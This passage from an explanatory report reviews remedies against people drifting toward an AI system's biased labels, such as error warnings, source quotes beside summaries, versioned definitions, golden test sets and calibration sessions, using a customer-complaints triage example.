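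A warning that the AI makes mistakes may do more. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in their three 2026 tissue-sample experiments. In the first, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, they warned more generally that AI systems can be biased and make errors.

| Errors on the samples the AI always got wrong | With the AI, no warning | With the AI, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
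|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second experiment | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third experiment | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

In every experiment, people who had read a warning made fewer of the AI's errors once the AI was off. This evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the difference was not statistically significant in the first and third experiments. In the third, the warning also had almost no benefit while the AI was on.

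The wording seemed to matter. Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. After the AI was turned off, this group's error rate was 13%, between those of the other two groups.

In the first two experiments, participants who had read the warning classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's bias about as often as those who had not. This is a serious limitation for a remedy against drift, because a category can shift most in cases like these, which the written rule does not settle.

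Warnings can also do harm if the machine is sound. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Because each experiment was a single short session, the experiments don't show whether employees would still heed a warning they had seen every day for a year.

### Showing the source beside the summary

Access to the original text helps prevent a faulty summary from changing what a rule means, because readers can restore exceptions that the summary left out. For example, a summary might say "missed appointments are not urgent" when the original rule makes an exception for medical equipment.

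But the reader has to look, and whether they do depends on how much effort it takes. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. By that standard, a link to a four-page complaint is a weak safeguard, because checking the summary against it takes as much effort as reading the complaint without a summary. Showing the exact sentence behind each line of the summary would be better. *AI Watchdog* also mentions a system that made users better at checking a data analysis by splitting it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

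Quoted sentences help readers spot distortions in a summary, but not omissions. If the summary leaves out the oxygen machine, nothing in it will lead the reader to the sentence that mentions it. The supplier could require staff to read some complaints in full, perhaps every tenth one. At three minutes per complaint, an employee who handles 40 a day would spend 12 minutes on this, compared with two hours for reading them all.

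### Written definitions with examples and version numbers

The handbook's one-sentence rule leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Examples from either side of the boundary leave less:

```
URGENT, version 4, from 1 March
Rule:             The customer may come to harm unless somebody acts within a day.
Just urgent:      Prepayment meter runs out tonight, insulin in the fridge.
Just not urgent:  Prepayment meter runs out tonight, no medical need at home.
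Order:            A new sparking fuse box comes before an old missed appointment.
New in version 4: Both prepayment examples.
Decided by:       Head of customer safety.
```

Each part guards against a different form of drift. The two prepayment examples show where the threshold is, the line about order sets how much danger counts relative to waiting time, and the rule defines what the word means. If the team stores the version number with every label, as Pinterest does, an analyst can later tell a change in policy from a change in the people applying it.

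If the supplier relabels its saved complaints before training anyone on version 4, it also learns how many more urgent complaints to expect and can hire engineers in time.

There is little evidence that written examples prevent or correct drift. In Lee and Kahng's experiment, students wrote more detailed rules when a tool supplied borderline cases, but the experiment did not test whether those rules kept anyone's judgement steady. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who rate the work of search dogs, found that at least some raters needed more than a written list of benchmarks, and suggests that raters discuss examples of each level.

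Definitions also take work to maintain. Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build products with language models, and one had spent two months adjusting instructions before settling for the existing version. If people add an example to a definition after every hard case, it may eventually grow so long that someone asks an AI system to summarise it, and the summary may change its meaning again.

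### Fixed test sets

Pinterest keeps a *golden set* of items that its specialists have carefully labelled. A new model or prompt must meet a preset standard on these items before the company uses it to measure how much content breaks a policy.

Even a change of prompt alone needs a test, because it can change what a model counts as a violation. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 two different prompts for the same policy on adult content and compared it with a single human reviewer. With a prompt meant to minimise false alarms, it caught 10.3 percentage points fewer of the violations than the reviewer did. With a balanced prompt, it caught 13.5 points more, but its false alarm rate was 16.5 points higher than the reviewer's. Staff who learned the policy from its labels would have learned a different boundary depending on the prompt.

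After launch, Pinterest tests the model on the newest items in the golden set, where a drop in quality suggests that the model handles new kinds of content poorly. It also reruns the same model and prompt on the old items. The results should match the earlier ones, so a difference suggests a technical fault.

If the tests show that labels have become less accurate, an organisation can correct the figures it has already published. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues use, rearranges the formula for the measured share:

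p = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

As before, p is the true share of urgent complaints, and r and f are the shares of urgent and other complaints that the team marks urgent. If r is 80% and f is 17.5% on the test set, the correction changes a reported urgent share of 30% to 20%. It doesn't change how the team judges complaints. It also assumes that the test set's meaning of "urgent" is correct, so the supplier first has to decide whether to reverse the change in meaning or adopt it.

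A golden set mainly takes specialists' time, so Pinterest keeps its set small and uses a model to pick items unlike those already in it. Pinterest reports that replacing the majority vote of three people with a tested language model made labelling over 30 times cheaper. These are the company's reports on its own system, and they include no comparison with a similar company that had no golden set.

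Tian and colleagues also observe that a language model is easier to correct than a workforce. An engineer can rewrite a prompt in seconds, but retraining reviewers around the world is slow and expensive. If reviewers have already adopted a biased model's boundary, fixing the model leaves most of the work undone.

### Joint rating sessions

In a joint rating session, everyone labels the same cases alone, and then the group compares answers and discusses the differences. Frame-of-reference training adds cases with an agreed right answer, so that people learn a common standard and not merely each other's opinions.

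Training can produce consistent raters across a large organisation. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) reports on a sample of Ontario practitioners who rate how well children and adolescents function in daily life. Reliability was high among both the 315 trained by outside experts and the 140 trained within their own organisations, which suggests that a supplier would not need to hire consultants to train raters.

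Evidence from staff appraisal is also encouraging. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites a meta-analysis in which training raters to observe behaviour closely improved their accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations. It adds that few studies have examined such training and that one was inconclusive.

But a calibration session can also fail, or cause the problem it was meant to solve. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 doctors marked videos of 242 medical students. Four days earlier, some of the doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four videos. They were stricter than the other doctors but no more accurate, apparently because the workshop had shifted their threshold.

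A short refresher doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Evaluation of arthroscopy and macroscopic scoring*, raters scored images of joints on two occasions. Just before each occasion, they reviewed a set of images they had scored together. Their scores still drifted from one occasion to the next, although 99% stayed within one point.

A team could copy the schedule used in one clinical study. The raters in *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* repeated their reliability exercise after every 20 new patients at each site and met once a year to reduce drift. They also returned to ambiguous cases after a month. The study did not test what would have happened without these sessions.

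A monthly 90-minute session would take the complaints team 12 working hours in total. The supplier should keep its anchor items out of these sessions and check the anchor results after the first few, in case the team has become stricter.

### Prompts to reflect

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose that people learn simple routines for monitoring their own thinking, which psychologists call *metacognition*. They identify four moments when a routine could help:

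- Before starting, users decide whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo.
- When an answer seems unusually persuasive, they ask for the strongest argument against it.
- Once a week or so, they look back for signs of drift, such as asking the same question in different words or feeling ever more certain.
- Before acting, they make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and wait a while if the stakes are high.

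Of the measures here, only this proposal starts from the idea that people who use AI drift gradually. It is a research agenda and has not yet been tested. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the closest evidence, a study of single decisions in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did.

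A weakness of routines that begin with "if I notice" is that people in the experiments on summaries and dots were poor judges of what had influenced them. Tying the routine to an event rather than a feeling would avoid this, for example by replacing "if the summary seems too neat, open the complaint" with "if the complaint mentions a medical condition, open it." Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also want to know whether the effect of such routines will fade with repetition. An employee who answers "Why might this be wrong?" forty times a day may soon give the same short answer each time.
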